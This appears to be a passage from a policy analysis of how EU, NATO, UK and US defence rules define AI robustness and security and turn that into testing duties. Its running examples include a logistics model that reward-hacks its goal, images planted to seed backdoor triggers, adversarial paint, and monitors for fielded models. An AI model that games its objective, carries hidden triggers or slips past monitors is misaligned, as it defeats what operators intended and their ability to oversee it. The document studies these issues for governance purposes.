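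Protecting a model against attack can make it less accurate on ordinary images. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and cybersecurity, but doesn't specify how engineers should weigh one against the other. The road authority may also know better than the developer how likely an attack is. The requirements also apply to the whole system, including sensors and backup plans, while most research measures only the model.

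The distinction has at least one practical consequence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out the recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act) that bear on Article 15. Under Recital 77, a product covered by the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products may show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by fulfilling those rules. This does not change the requirements on robustness and accuracy. A developer might therefore use this route for the painted roof but would have to deal with snow separately. If Article 15 had used one word for both problems, the developer could have argued that a cybersecurity assessment was enough.

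### A statute that leaves out the armed forces

The EU AI Act does not protect a soldier who relies on the vehicle finder. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. One reason is constitutional, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* adds that public international law governs the use of force and is a more suitable framework for military AI.

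The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends its vehicle finder to the road authority for managing traffic, the Act covers that use. Both organisations could run the same software, with the same weakness in snow, but only the road authority would have duties under Article 15. Many cases will be harder to classify, because a government may use one system against both foreign spies and ordinary criminals. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, criticises lawmakers for paying too little attention to the difficulty of separating national security from public security.

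Even civilian providers have not yet had to meet Article 15. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reported that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the EU delayed them so that the necessary standards and support measures would be in place first.

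That reason supports the complaint about vague wording. Lawmakers had distinguished between the failures by 2021, but companies still lacked technical standards specifying what to measure. Meanwhile, Article 15 may influence the way careful companies design their systems, but no authority has enforced it.

### NATO: the Pentagon's principle with a word restored

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. Under the reliability principle, applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and their "safety, security, and robustness" will be subject to testing and assurance. Most of this comes from the principles the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, but NATO's text has "robustness" where the Pentagon's has "effectiveness". The Pentagon's advisers had also used "robustness" in their draft, but the Pentagon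 replaced it.

Testing for "robustness", the restored word, means varying the conditions, but testing for "effectiveness" was more likely to expose a wrong goal like the convoy program's. NATO's governability principle partly makes up for the loss of "effectiveness" because it calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, but this helps only if somebody recognises that the consequences are unintended.

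NATO did not define safety, security or robustness in the principle. Elsewhere in the strategy, it connected reliability with protecting AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. Snow and paint therefore both come under reliability, as they did in the Defense Innovation Board's explanation of its draft.

The more important addition in NATO's text was that testing may go through established certification procedures, either the alliance's own or those of its members. For a certificate to mean anything, NATO needs a standard for what a system has to pass. NATO Library dates the start of work on an AI certification standard to 7 February 2023. According to the British ministry's directive on AI, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing it in November 2024.

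NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that generative AI had become a top priority, but that the full document was not public and the official summary had few details. The summary keeps the six principles and calls for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with a network of test centres. It does not specify test conditions, such as how much snow or what kind of attack to include.

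An international alliance has reasons to leave open what robustness tests must cover, because its members have different forces and fight in different climates. But if one country tests only against bad weather and another only against attackers, both can truthfully report that they tested for robustness.

### The United Kingdom: from non-aligned AI to a directive

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021 before the Ministry of Defence had released its own AI strategy, covered the problem of AI with the wrong goals only in its most extreme form. Ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI whose aims differ from people's. The strategy made a government office responsible for coordinating assessments of long-term AI risks, and left the Ministry of Defence to explain how it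 would develop and use AI. It did not advise someone buying a logistics program, for example, to check what the program was counting.

The UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) with a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which contains five ethical principles. The last requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". This is no clearer than the Pentagon's list of adjectives from 2019, although "demonstrably" implies that someone has to produce evidence.

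The UK Ministry of Defence supplied definitions two years later in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook, and this one uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

JSP 936 calls a system "reliable" if it behaves as intended within acceptable limits, and "robust" if it responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. "Secure" covers protection against adversaries, accidental data loss, and risks in how AI components interact with other systems, so the three terms do not completely separate accidents from attacks.

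Whether a failure concerns robustness or reliability depends largely on what the ministry calls the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. If the vehicle finder's domain covers only summer, a January photograph tests its robustness, and a suitable response might be to warn the analyst. If the domain includes winter, missing a truck under snow is a failure of reliability. The engineers must define the domain and tell operators what it is. Testing must cover the whole domain, including its edges and realistic rare cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside it.

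The directive deals with the other failures as follows:

- **Painted truck roof.** Security analyses must consider whether a misleading input could cause a wrong output.
- **Planted training images.** The same analyses must cover poisoned data. Teams must also record where all training and test data came from, including data from suppliers.
- **Careless labels.** Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Training, test and verification data must be separate, with a separate team using the verification data.
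- **Wrong goal.** Engineers should justify the measures they use to optimise a design. Where a system learns a required behaviour, the training method and data requirements must together meet the intent of the requirement.

The ministry did not name reward hacking or specification failure, but the word "intent" gives a tester grounds to reject a program that behaves this way. If the convoy program is required to keep both camps supplied, the tester can reject one that sends all ten trucks to Camp A, however many deliveries it makes. The directive also keeps verification separate from validation, which it explains as asking "did we build the right thing". The tester still depends on someone having written a sensible requirement.

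### How good is good enough?

In JSP 936, which covers everything from personnel software to weapons, the UK Ministry of Defence requires each team to define targets for its own system, rather than setting numerical targets for all of them. The team must then demonstrate that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. This requirement is much closer to an engineer's reliability claim than the Pentagon's 2020 principle, which requires testing but no target.

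When AI replaces an existing method, a team may be able to show that it is "Globally At Least Equivalent", or no worse overall than what it replaces. This sounds cautious, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose human analysts find 92 percent of vehicles in every season. The model finds 99 percent when there is no snow and 75 percent when there is, and snow lies for a quarter of the year. Its average is

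0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.93

The model does slightly better than the analysts on average over the year, but much worse all winter. A team that looked only at the average could satisfy the comparison requirement. The other requirements, on testing across the whole domain, should reveal the problem as long as the team reports results for each condition.

JSP 936 also lets teams adapt requirements that a particular system cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. These qualifications make it hard to know from the text alone how strictly a project has to follow a "must". However, the directive is firm that the ministry's teams must not use AI where it makes gaining confidence in a system too difficult.

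Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations has to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and send an annual statement of ethical assurance to the department's second most senior civil servant. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the first year. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, all the major organisations had appointed an officer. The appointments are evidence that the directive changed how the ministry organises its work, but not that anyone found a wrong goal or rejected a weak model.

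In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and other leaders wrote to staff, in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), about the importance of adopting AI faster than the country's adversaries. The directive's requirements for separate data and for tests in every relevant condition take time, so a team under pressure may be tempted to use the permitted exceptions more often.

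In February 2025 the British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to signal more attention to crime and national security. The old and new names could be identical in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### Did clearer wording go with more specific duties?

| | China | European Union | NATO | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main wording | *Anquan*, translated as "safe" or "secure" | "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" | "Safety, security, and robustness" | "Reliable, robust and secure" |
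| Distinction kept | Adversarial attacks and poor labelling have separate entries | Accidents and attacks are in separate paragraphs | Three qualities, without definitions | Three qualities, each with a definition |
| Distinction lost | "Robustness" covers both accidents and attacks | No name for a wrong goal | Accidents and attacks both come under reliability | No name for a wrong goal; security includes some accidents |
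| Rule or test | Voluntary framework; numerical checks on chatbot data | Statutory duties for high-risk civilian systems | Testing and certification | Compulsory testing, security analysis and records of data |
| Latest change | Framework revised in September 2025 | Duties postponed in July 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 | Strategy revised in July 2024 | Directive issued in November 2024; first report in 2025 |

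Clearer wording generally went with more specific duties. The EU and Britain separated the terms most carefully and imposed the most detailed requirements, while NATO left its terms undefined and was still working on its certification standard three years after it adopted the principle. The Chinese chatbot rules are an exception. They include exact numbers even though *anquan* covers both safety and security, because TC260 described the unacceptable content in detail instead of relying on the general word.

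The order of events gives some reason to doubt that clear wording caused the duties. British officials used "reliable, robust and secure" as a slogan in 2022 and defined the words when they had to write a directive. In Brussels, experts put attacks under robustness in voluntary guidelines in 2019, and officials separated the two when they drafted a law two years later. Drafters have more reason to be exact when people must obey the text and lawyers will argue over it. The decision to regulate may therefore have produced both the sharper wording and the specific duties. Four cases are too few to test this properly, and they are not all independent, since British officials worked with NATO on its rules.

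Definitions also mattered less for wrong goals than for attacks. None of the four named the ordinary version of this failure, but EU lawmakers required developers to record what a system optimises for, and the British ministry required learned behaviour to meet the intent behind it. An assessor could use either rule to object to the convoy program without knowing the term "reward hacking".

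## What did suppliers and testers have to do as a result?

The oldest American rule on failures in autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, predates the AI strategies. The department issued it in November 2012, four years before the first national AI research plan. Later documents added duties specific to machine learning. Only some of those documents cite a strategy, so the origin of each duty needs a separate check.

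### One definition of failure, two editions

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive defined a failure as any real or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its one list of possible causes included human error, malfunctions, poor communications and software coding errors, as well as enemy cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

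Every failure of the vehicle finder fits this definition. Snow is an unanticipated situation if the engineers did not plan for it. The painted roof is a form of spoofing, the planted pictures can count as infiltration of the supply chain, and careless labels are human error. A wrong goal also fits, because the definition includes the words "intended or designed". The convoy program performs as its engineers designed it, but not as the commander intended. The directive covers only weapons, however, so it applies to a vehicle finder in a drone that picks its own targets but not to the same model when it helps to draw maps.

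Whether this broad definition led to broader testing can be checked by comparing the two editions. When the Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023, it repeated the list of causes almost word for word, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. But it added several testing duties:

- Testers must repeatedly check how well a weapon withstands cyber attacks.
- They must verify that any AI is "robust according to design requirements".
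- They must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data.
- After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests.

The definition stayed the same, so it cannot explain why the duties changed. But it may have made the added duties easier to justify, since the department was already responsible for minimising every kind of failure on the list.

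Two of the new duties, reprogramming quickly and watching for changes, help against distribution shift. For the vehicle finder, quick reprogramming would mean adding winter photographs, retraining the model and returning it to the unit while there is still snow. It would also help if an enemy found a pattern that fools the model. The unit should learn from the monitoring that it needs the new version.

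Other edits gave testers more latitude. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 text required measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer wording is more accurate, because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will perform. The 2023 text also replaced the adaptive adversary with one "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a tester could reasonably leave out the patches as big as football fields that RAND calculated. It calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but gives no figures.

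The armed services carry out the tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent Pentagon office, judges the results for the programmes that office oversees. Most new types of autonomous weapon also need approval from three senior officials, before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary may waive these approvals in an urgent case, but the directive's waiver paragraph does not cover the testing requirements. The 2012 version of that paragraph also ruled out waiving the legal review. The 2023 version does not, although a separate passage still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

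The 2012 duties predate the strategies, so the strategies cannot have caused them. Jamming and decoys were familiar military problems long before adversarial examples became a concern. Accidents may also have influenced the drafters. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements", and in 2003 American Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. However, neither edition of the directive cites those shootdowns.

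Officials attributed the 2023 revision to new technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023). Another, routine reason was that the directive, as first issued, was set to expire on 21 November 2022, two months before the new edition appeared. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, described the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as the first major update since then.

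### A strategy that became binding for weapons

In June 2022 the department published its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a plan for applying the 2020 ethical principles. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* called the principles "not quite sufficient" as a guide to developing, buying and operating AI. The Pathway assigned more specific tasks to particular offices. One result was the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments that teams can use to check a project against the principles. The toolkit's owners describe the process as voluntary, so teams can skip it without a waiver.

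The rules are different for weapons. Under the 2023 directive, AI in weapons "will be consistent with" the Pathway. The services must also use "robust AI", which the directive defines by reference to the Pathway, so that weapons are "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

This is the clearest case of a strategy's wording appearing in an American order. The Defense Department had promised resilience to "adversarial spoofing" in its 2019 strategy summary, and Horvitz and colleagues had defined robustness as resilience in real-world settings, including under attack. The 2012 directive has no such sentence, and the 2023 directive cites the Pathway by name.

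The practical effect is less clear, because spoofing was already among the causes of failure in 2012 and testers already had to consider adaptive adversaries. The new sentence added an explicit duty to design AI with attacks in mind. But testers check robustness against "design requirements", so the duty has little effect until somebody writes a requirement, such as that the system must find nine in ten vehicles in snow.

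### Red-teaming for flaws as well as attacks

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, dealt mainly with civilian AI. It defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often with its developers. The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, and risks from misuse.

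Under this definition, a red team could question a system's goal, because sending every truck to Camp A is undesirable behaviour even if no enemy is involved. NSCAI's chapter on threats had recommended red teams only for testing against attacks. The broader definition still described red teams as adopting "adversarial methods", and people trained to break into a system may not think to ask a quartermaster what Camp B needs.

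The order required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report their red-team results to the Department of Commerce. For most models, the requirement applied above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The order set no passing standard, so a company that reported a serious flaw still complied, and the report itself did not stop it from releasing the model. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

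This duty probably did not come from a defence strategy. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, and leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models in this way. The broad definition suits chatbots, which can insult a user or give dangerous advice without anyone attacking them.

### Rules for high-impact uses

The same order called for a national security memorandum on AI, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024. An accompanying framework prohibited defence and intelligence agencies from using AI in some ways and required extra precautions for uses it classed as high-impact. Before using AI for a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, and have it reviewed by people who had not developed it.

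The framework sorted AI uses mainly by their potential harm, such as endangering safety or violating civil liberties, and did not set separate tests for distribution shift and adversarial examples. It required testing to provide evidence that a system would achieve its intended purpose, a requirement the convoy program would fail. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a precaution in writing, for instance if the precaution would seriously impede critical operations.

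These precautions closely resemble those that the White House budget office had set for civilian agencies in March 2024. The 2023 order and the civilian rules therefore explain the framework better than the department's own AI strategies do. The order that revoked Biden's 2023 order also started a review of all his national security memoranda to decide whether any should be rescinded. The Department of the Air Force's website mistakenly lists the framework as a Treasury publication.

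### The test manual of December 2024

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued on 9 December 2024, set out much more detailed duties. It covers operational testing under realistic conditions and live-fire testing, which originally showed how vehicles and weapons withstood real munitions and now includes other threats.

To meet the manual's requirements, the vehicle finder would need an independent test dataset. Developers could not see the test images, and none could appear in the training data. The images would have to represent real operations and include examples unlike those used in training, to show that the finder was robust to "changing operational and environmental conditions". A test team could therefore include January photographs even if the developer had collected only summer ones.

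*AI Security*, an extract from Siva Kumar and Anderson's book on attacks against machine learning, describes the kind of mistake this should prevent. The Air Force trained an experimental model to detect missiles, and it scored about 90 percent. Its accuracy fell to about 25 percent in field tests because the training data contained missiles only at an oblique angle and the field tests included vertical ones. Nobody had attacked the model, and the Air Force never deployed it.

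The manual also handles the vehicle finder's wrong goal fairly well, although it never names specification failure. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If a photograph has 10,000 tiles and 50 contain vehicles, the three measures give very different pictures of two useless models:

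| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every tile | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flags no tile | 0% | Undefined | 99.5% |

A supplier could make either model look excellent by reporting only one of the three figures, but not by reporting all of them. Testers must also record how often a system performs unintended tasks. The manual does not set a required score or number of trials, so a programme that wants 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence has to work out for itself that it needs 299 trials without a failure.

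The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning is the source of most published cases of reward hacking. The manual would therefore not apply to the convoy program, which learned from rewards by trial and error, or to language models. Such systems are still subject to testing under the parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers the department's systems more generally, but their testers have no equivalent procedures for AI.

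There was a reasonable case for waiting, because a manual that prescribed immature tests might give commanders false confidence. Three months later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offered non-binding guidance on testing AI during development. The office responsible for it acknowledged in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the necessary methods and tools were "still emerging".

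### Precise duties, uneven definitions

The manual usually makes clear what a system must be robust against. One passage calls for robustness against adversarial inputs and another for robustness to changing conditions, so a supplier could not satisfy both with a single noise test. Live-fire tests must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, which are close to the names researchers use for attacks.

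The glossary is less reliable. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI. Researchers use the word for an attack that copies a model or recovers its training data. The glossary defines interrogation as "questioning or querying an AI system", which would include asking a chatbot for a summary. A tester who knew the research would understand what the drafters wanted, but someone relying on the glossary could run the wrong test.

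Poisoning also has two meanings. The glossary defines it as an attack, but under the rules for test plans, testers should consider "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". The second phrase covers both the careless contractor and the person who planted orange squares, although the two cases need different checks.

"Emergent behavior" also has two meanings. The glossary uses it for unexpected results of interactions among simple components, much as Horvitz and colleagues did. Elsewhere, testers must describe emergent behavior that appears as a system "learns and changes its behavior", which is the meaning in the 2016 research plan. Both effects deserve testing, but a frozen model, which no longer learns, can show only the first.

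### What suppliers hand over, and who can make exceptions

The manual places duties on programme managers, not directly on suppliers. Managers must make sure that testers can obtain training data, trained models and the rights to use them. They must also provide "model cards" and "data cards", short documents describing what a model can do and how its data was collected. Test organisations help to write contract terms that give them access to the developer's training methods. Under these terms, the maker of the vehicle finder could have to hand over all 100,000 labelled photographs and have no right to see the independent test set.

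The test director approves exceptions for systems on the office's oversight list, but the manual names no equivalent official for other systems. The manual includes the 2020 ethical principles among the things to evaluate. It cites the Pathway and the toolkit, but not the department's 2018 AI strategy or its 2023 successor.

The core duties came more from Congress than from the machine-learning vocabulary. The manual cites the laws behind operational and live-fire testing, which date from the 1980s, and a provision passed in 2021 that required the department to extend survivability testing to non-kinetic threats, those that do damage without a physical strike. An attack on a model fits that description. Testers already had to test military systems against threats, and the machine-learning vocabulary determined which attacks they had to try.

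### Triggers that no tester can list

The manual requires tests with poisoned data. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a 2023 National Academies study for the Air Force, had already warned that such tests can never be complete, because it is "intractable" to test a model against every possible trigger for a hidden backdoor.

If a trigger is one mark on a truck roof, and testers consider eight shapes, 16 colours and ten sizes, there are 1,280 possible marks, which a patient team could try. If the trigger is a pair of different marks, there are 818,560 combinations. An attacker can also use something that is not on the testers' list, such as a reflection or a camouflage net.

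The committee proposed restricting access to the data and building monitors for models in service. Testers would insert a backdoor into a model, activate it, and check that the monitor detected the change. This test is practical, but it works best for attacks that visibly lower performance. If a monitor receives only output showing an empty road, it may not detect that the model has missed a truck.

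The National Academies also addressed natural failures, giving the example of a model trained without data from freezing weather. They observed that models cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs, and recommended testing for these effects in operational trials and retraining on new data where necessary.

Even so, they blurred two of the distinctions that researchers make. Their term "AI corruption" covers "deliberate or unintentional manipulation", and their examples of its sources include an intruder, a hardware fault and fog. They also used an experiment on stop signs to illustrate the harm done by a little extra sensor noise. That experiment tested an adversarial attack, in which researchers designed marks on the signs to cause errors, so it provides little evidence about random noise.

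The study supports the later manual's approach of testing the whole system and repeating tests after deployment. But the manual does not list it among its references, so the study is weak evidence of where the duties came from.

### The office that owed the definitions

The manual relied on the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to explain what AI requirements should contain and how to make them testable. Twenty-five days earlier, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) had published an evaluation finding that the office was behind on its own policies.

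The department had formed CDAO from four organisations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which auditors had criticised in 2020. The Deputy Secretary wanted a directive by 1 June 2022 setting out the new office's powers. Two years later, that directive and the instruction for carrying it out were both still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination involved and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

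More than 60 documents still assigned work to the four former organisations, and the two drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of those documents. CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for it.

The evaluators recommended that an implementation plan for the 2023 AI strategy define the department's key terms. CDAO replied that the definitions belonged in formal policy, by which it meant the unfinished instruction. This was sensible because an instruction binds people and a plan may not. But the delay left each office to write its own definitions, as the test office did in its glossary. The Inspector General closed the recommendation on the plan after receiving a completed version, but left the recommendation on the two policies open.

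These findings suggest that duties did not simply follow from strategy. The test office issued its binding manual while CDAO was still working on the policies meant to organise the department's AI work.

### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth reduced the operational test office from 94 people to about 45, arguing that a review had found redundant functions that no law required. The office still had to oversee test standards, judge weapons, and approve test plans under the 2023 directive, and decide on exceptions under the manual. With fewer staff, it might concentrate on the most important programmes, and the services also have their own test agencies.

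The department continued to publish test guidance, including a September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that lists the 2023 AI strategy and the weapons directive among its relevant policies (Department of Defense, 2025). This is direct evidence that a strategy informed advice to testers, though the advice does not bind them.

*War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported the release of a new manual on testing for cyber weaknesses during development. For the corresponding tests of AI, the department had issued only a guidebook, which is less formal. Cybersecurity, the older field, had settled procedures to put in a manual, while the tools for assessing AI were still changing.

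### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War issued a new AI strategy as a signed memorandum, so parts of it are orders (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, so the word could mean alignment with users' intentions or with laws and values. It could even mean coordination among offices, since Hegseth elsewhere asks for policies that align with the memorandum. The sentence comes in a passage on speed and does not authorise anyone to deploy a system that has failed a test.

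In another passage, Hegseth said he wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and several other activities. The sentence ends by referring to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the blockers include testing rules themselves, although "blockers" to testing would literally mean obstacles to it. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said that barriers including those in test and evaluation were now "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

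The memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive operational testing of major systems, because Congress requires it. But the rule that test images must include unfamiliar conditions and the list of attacks on AI both come from a departmental manual, so under the memorandum the board could waive these AI-specific requirements.

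Suppliers must now also enable the department to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The memorandum makes this a "primary procurement criterion", along with benchmarks for whether a model answers objectively. It does not give the same status to a low failure rate or resistance to attack. Contracts must allow any lawful use. The memorandum measures progress by speed, use and effect on missions.

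A 30-day deadline leaves enough time for some serious testing. Suppose a department approves a language model for ten kinds of task and tests each with 299 examples. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each answer, the 2,990 answers take 1,495 hours, which nine people could finish in a month of 21 eight-hour working days. Preparing realistic examples would take more time, and they would have to start again with the next model. Whether the testing happens depends on the staff available and on whether anyone is allowed to delay a release when the results are bad.

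Hegseth's preference for trying AI in the field also has some merit, because field trials reveal obvious failures quickly. Soldiers at Camp B would notice missing supplies faster than a committee reviewing the convoy program's reward would. But field trials can miss silent errors, such as a truck that the vehicle finder fails to report, and backdoors that no one has used yet.

### Duties that the department cannot waive by memorandum

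Congress had begun to put more AI duties into law. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 required the Defense Department to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, but it did not prevent the changes or require any particular test.

The act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, went further. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that the House and Senate committee versions called for AI governance and teams to oversee and assess models. The final act required a cross-functional team by June 2026 and a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027.

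Another clause required a policy on AI security and named threats such as model tampering, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a language model reads) and the copying of models. Unlike the 2024 test manual, the policy therefore had to deal with attacks on generative AI. A separate clause called for security requirements for contractors. There was no similar list of threats for specification failure, though the team assessing models could include it.

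The contractor clause builds on the department's existing cybersecurity requirements. Those requirements and pressure from Congress explain the clause more directly than the promise of "robust" AI in the 2019 strategy summary does. The latest revision of Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons, was still pending in late July 2026, so the 2023 testing chapter still applied.

| Document | What must someone show? | Which failures? | By whom? | Who may waive it? | Most likely source of the duty |
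|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | A weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy | Errors, accidents and deception | Armed services | Deputy Secretary, for senior approvals only | Military experience and older test rules |
| Pathway, 2022 | Consistency with the ethical principles | Mainly through the term "robust AI" | Project teams, voluntarily except for weapons | No waiver needed for the voluntary toolkit | 2020 principles |
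| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | As in 2012, plus robust AI, quick reprogramming and monitoring | The 2012 list, plus adversarial attacks | Armed services | Deputy Secretary, for senior approvals only | 2012 directive; the Pathway for "robust AI" |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Results of red-team tests, with no pass mark | Flaws, unwanted behaviour and misuse | Developers of the largest models | President revoked it in 2025 | Companies' promises and an older statute |
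| National security framework, 2024 | Realistic tests and independent review of high-impact uses | Defined mainly by possible harm | Defence and intelligence agencies | Agency's chief AI officer | 2023 order and civilian rules |
| Manual 5000.101, 2024 | The whole system works and can survive threats | New conditions, poisoning and other attacks | Programme managers and test organisations | Test director, for systems under oversight | Test statutes; the principles for some measures |
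| AI strategy memorandum, 2026 | Fast deployment, use and effect on missions | Accepts "imperfect alignment", undefined | CDAO and project leaders | Board may waive non-statutory rules | The administration's policy of faster adoption |
| Defense authorization act, fiscal 2026 | A security policy and assessments of models | Named attacks; wider assessment of models | The department, and suppliers through contracts | Outside the board's power | Congress and existing cybersecurity rules |

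Siva Kumar and Anderson write that the NSCAI report convinced Congress to give the department's AI testers more resources, and that the 2021 authorization act included more than 19 recommendations from the final report. But the act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report appeared, so the final report could not have caused its provisions. The commission's interim reports could have influenced the act, and the final report may have repeated the same recommendations. In the extract, Siva Kumar and Anderson do not identify a testing clause that Congress copied from the commission.

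## Where did the research money go?

In a footnote to its 2021 final report, the NSCAI stated that less than 1 percent of AI research and development funding went to the security of AI systems, and cited this as evidence of "inadequate investment". The figure came from one remark at a conference, and the people who repeated it gave no calculation. It would have been hard to check because federal budgets do not record which kind of failure a project addresses. The research programmes are easier to compare because their announcements describe the problem each agency wanted to solve.

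### One remark, repeated

The footnote leads to an article on the website of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Nathan Strout wrote the article, *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019), for the defence news outlet C4ISRNET. It covers a panel on 4 September 2019 at which Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, said that developers had built many current techniques "without intelligent adversaries in mind". Strout also reported Matheny's figure of less than 1 percent, without a source. The article does not specify whether Matheny meant American or worldwide funding, or public or private.

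Ben Buchanan, a colleague of Matheny's at CSET, repeated the estimate that autumn after testifying at a House hearing on cyber threats. He credited Matheny and gave the share as "only around 1%". The same text appeared in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, and as CSET's *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*. The commissioners wrote "It has been estimated" and cited Strout's article. The footnote does not show that the estimate came from Matheny, who was a member of the commission.

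All these publications therefore rely on the judgment of one person, Matheny. He was informed, having run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, and co-led work on the 2016 research plan. But the figure was 18 months old when the commission published it, and the government had started new security programmes in the meantime.

The estimate is also hard to use without a definition of "funding". *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal non-defence spending on AI research and development at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. One percent of the federal sum is about $33 million, while one percent of the two sums together is about $1.1 billion. Much private investment pays for things other than research, so a careful estimate would need a third figure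 that counts only research.

### Three of 28 organisations

The commissioners also wrote that only three of 28 surveyed organisations had "the right tools in place to secure their ML systems". This figure has a better source, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), for which Siva Kumar, Nyström and six colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed organisations about attacks on machine learning.

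They spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, though in some cases one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and most operated in the United States or Europe. The team left out start-ups and warned that its sample might not represent industry as a whole. (The table of organisation types adds up to 29, so at least one entry is wrong or counted twice.)

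Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they did not. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The commission's "three of 28" counts these government bodies as if they lacked the tools. Leaving them out raises the share that said they secured their systems only from 11 to 12 percent, but the distinction matters in a report about the government's own preparedness, because at most one of the four government organisations gave a usable answer.

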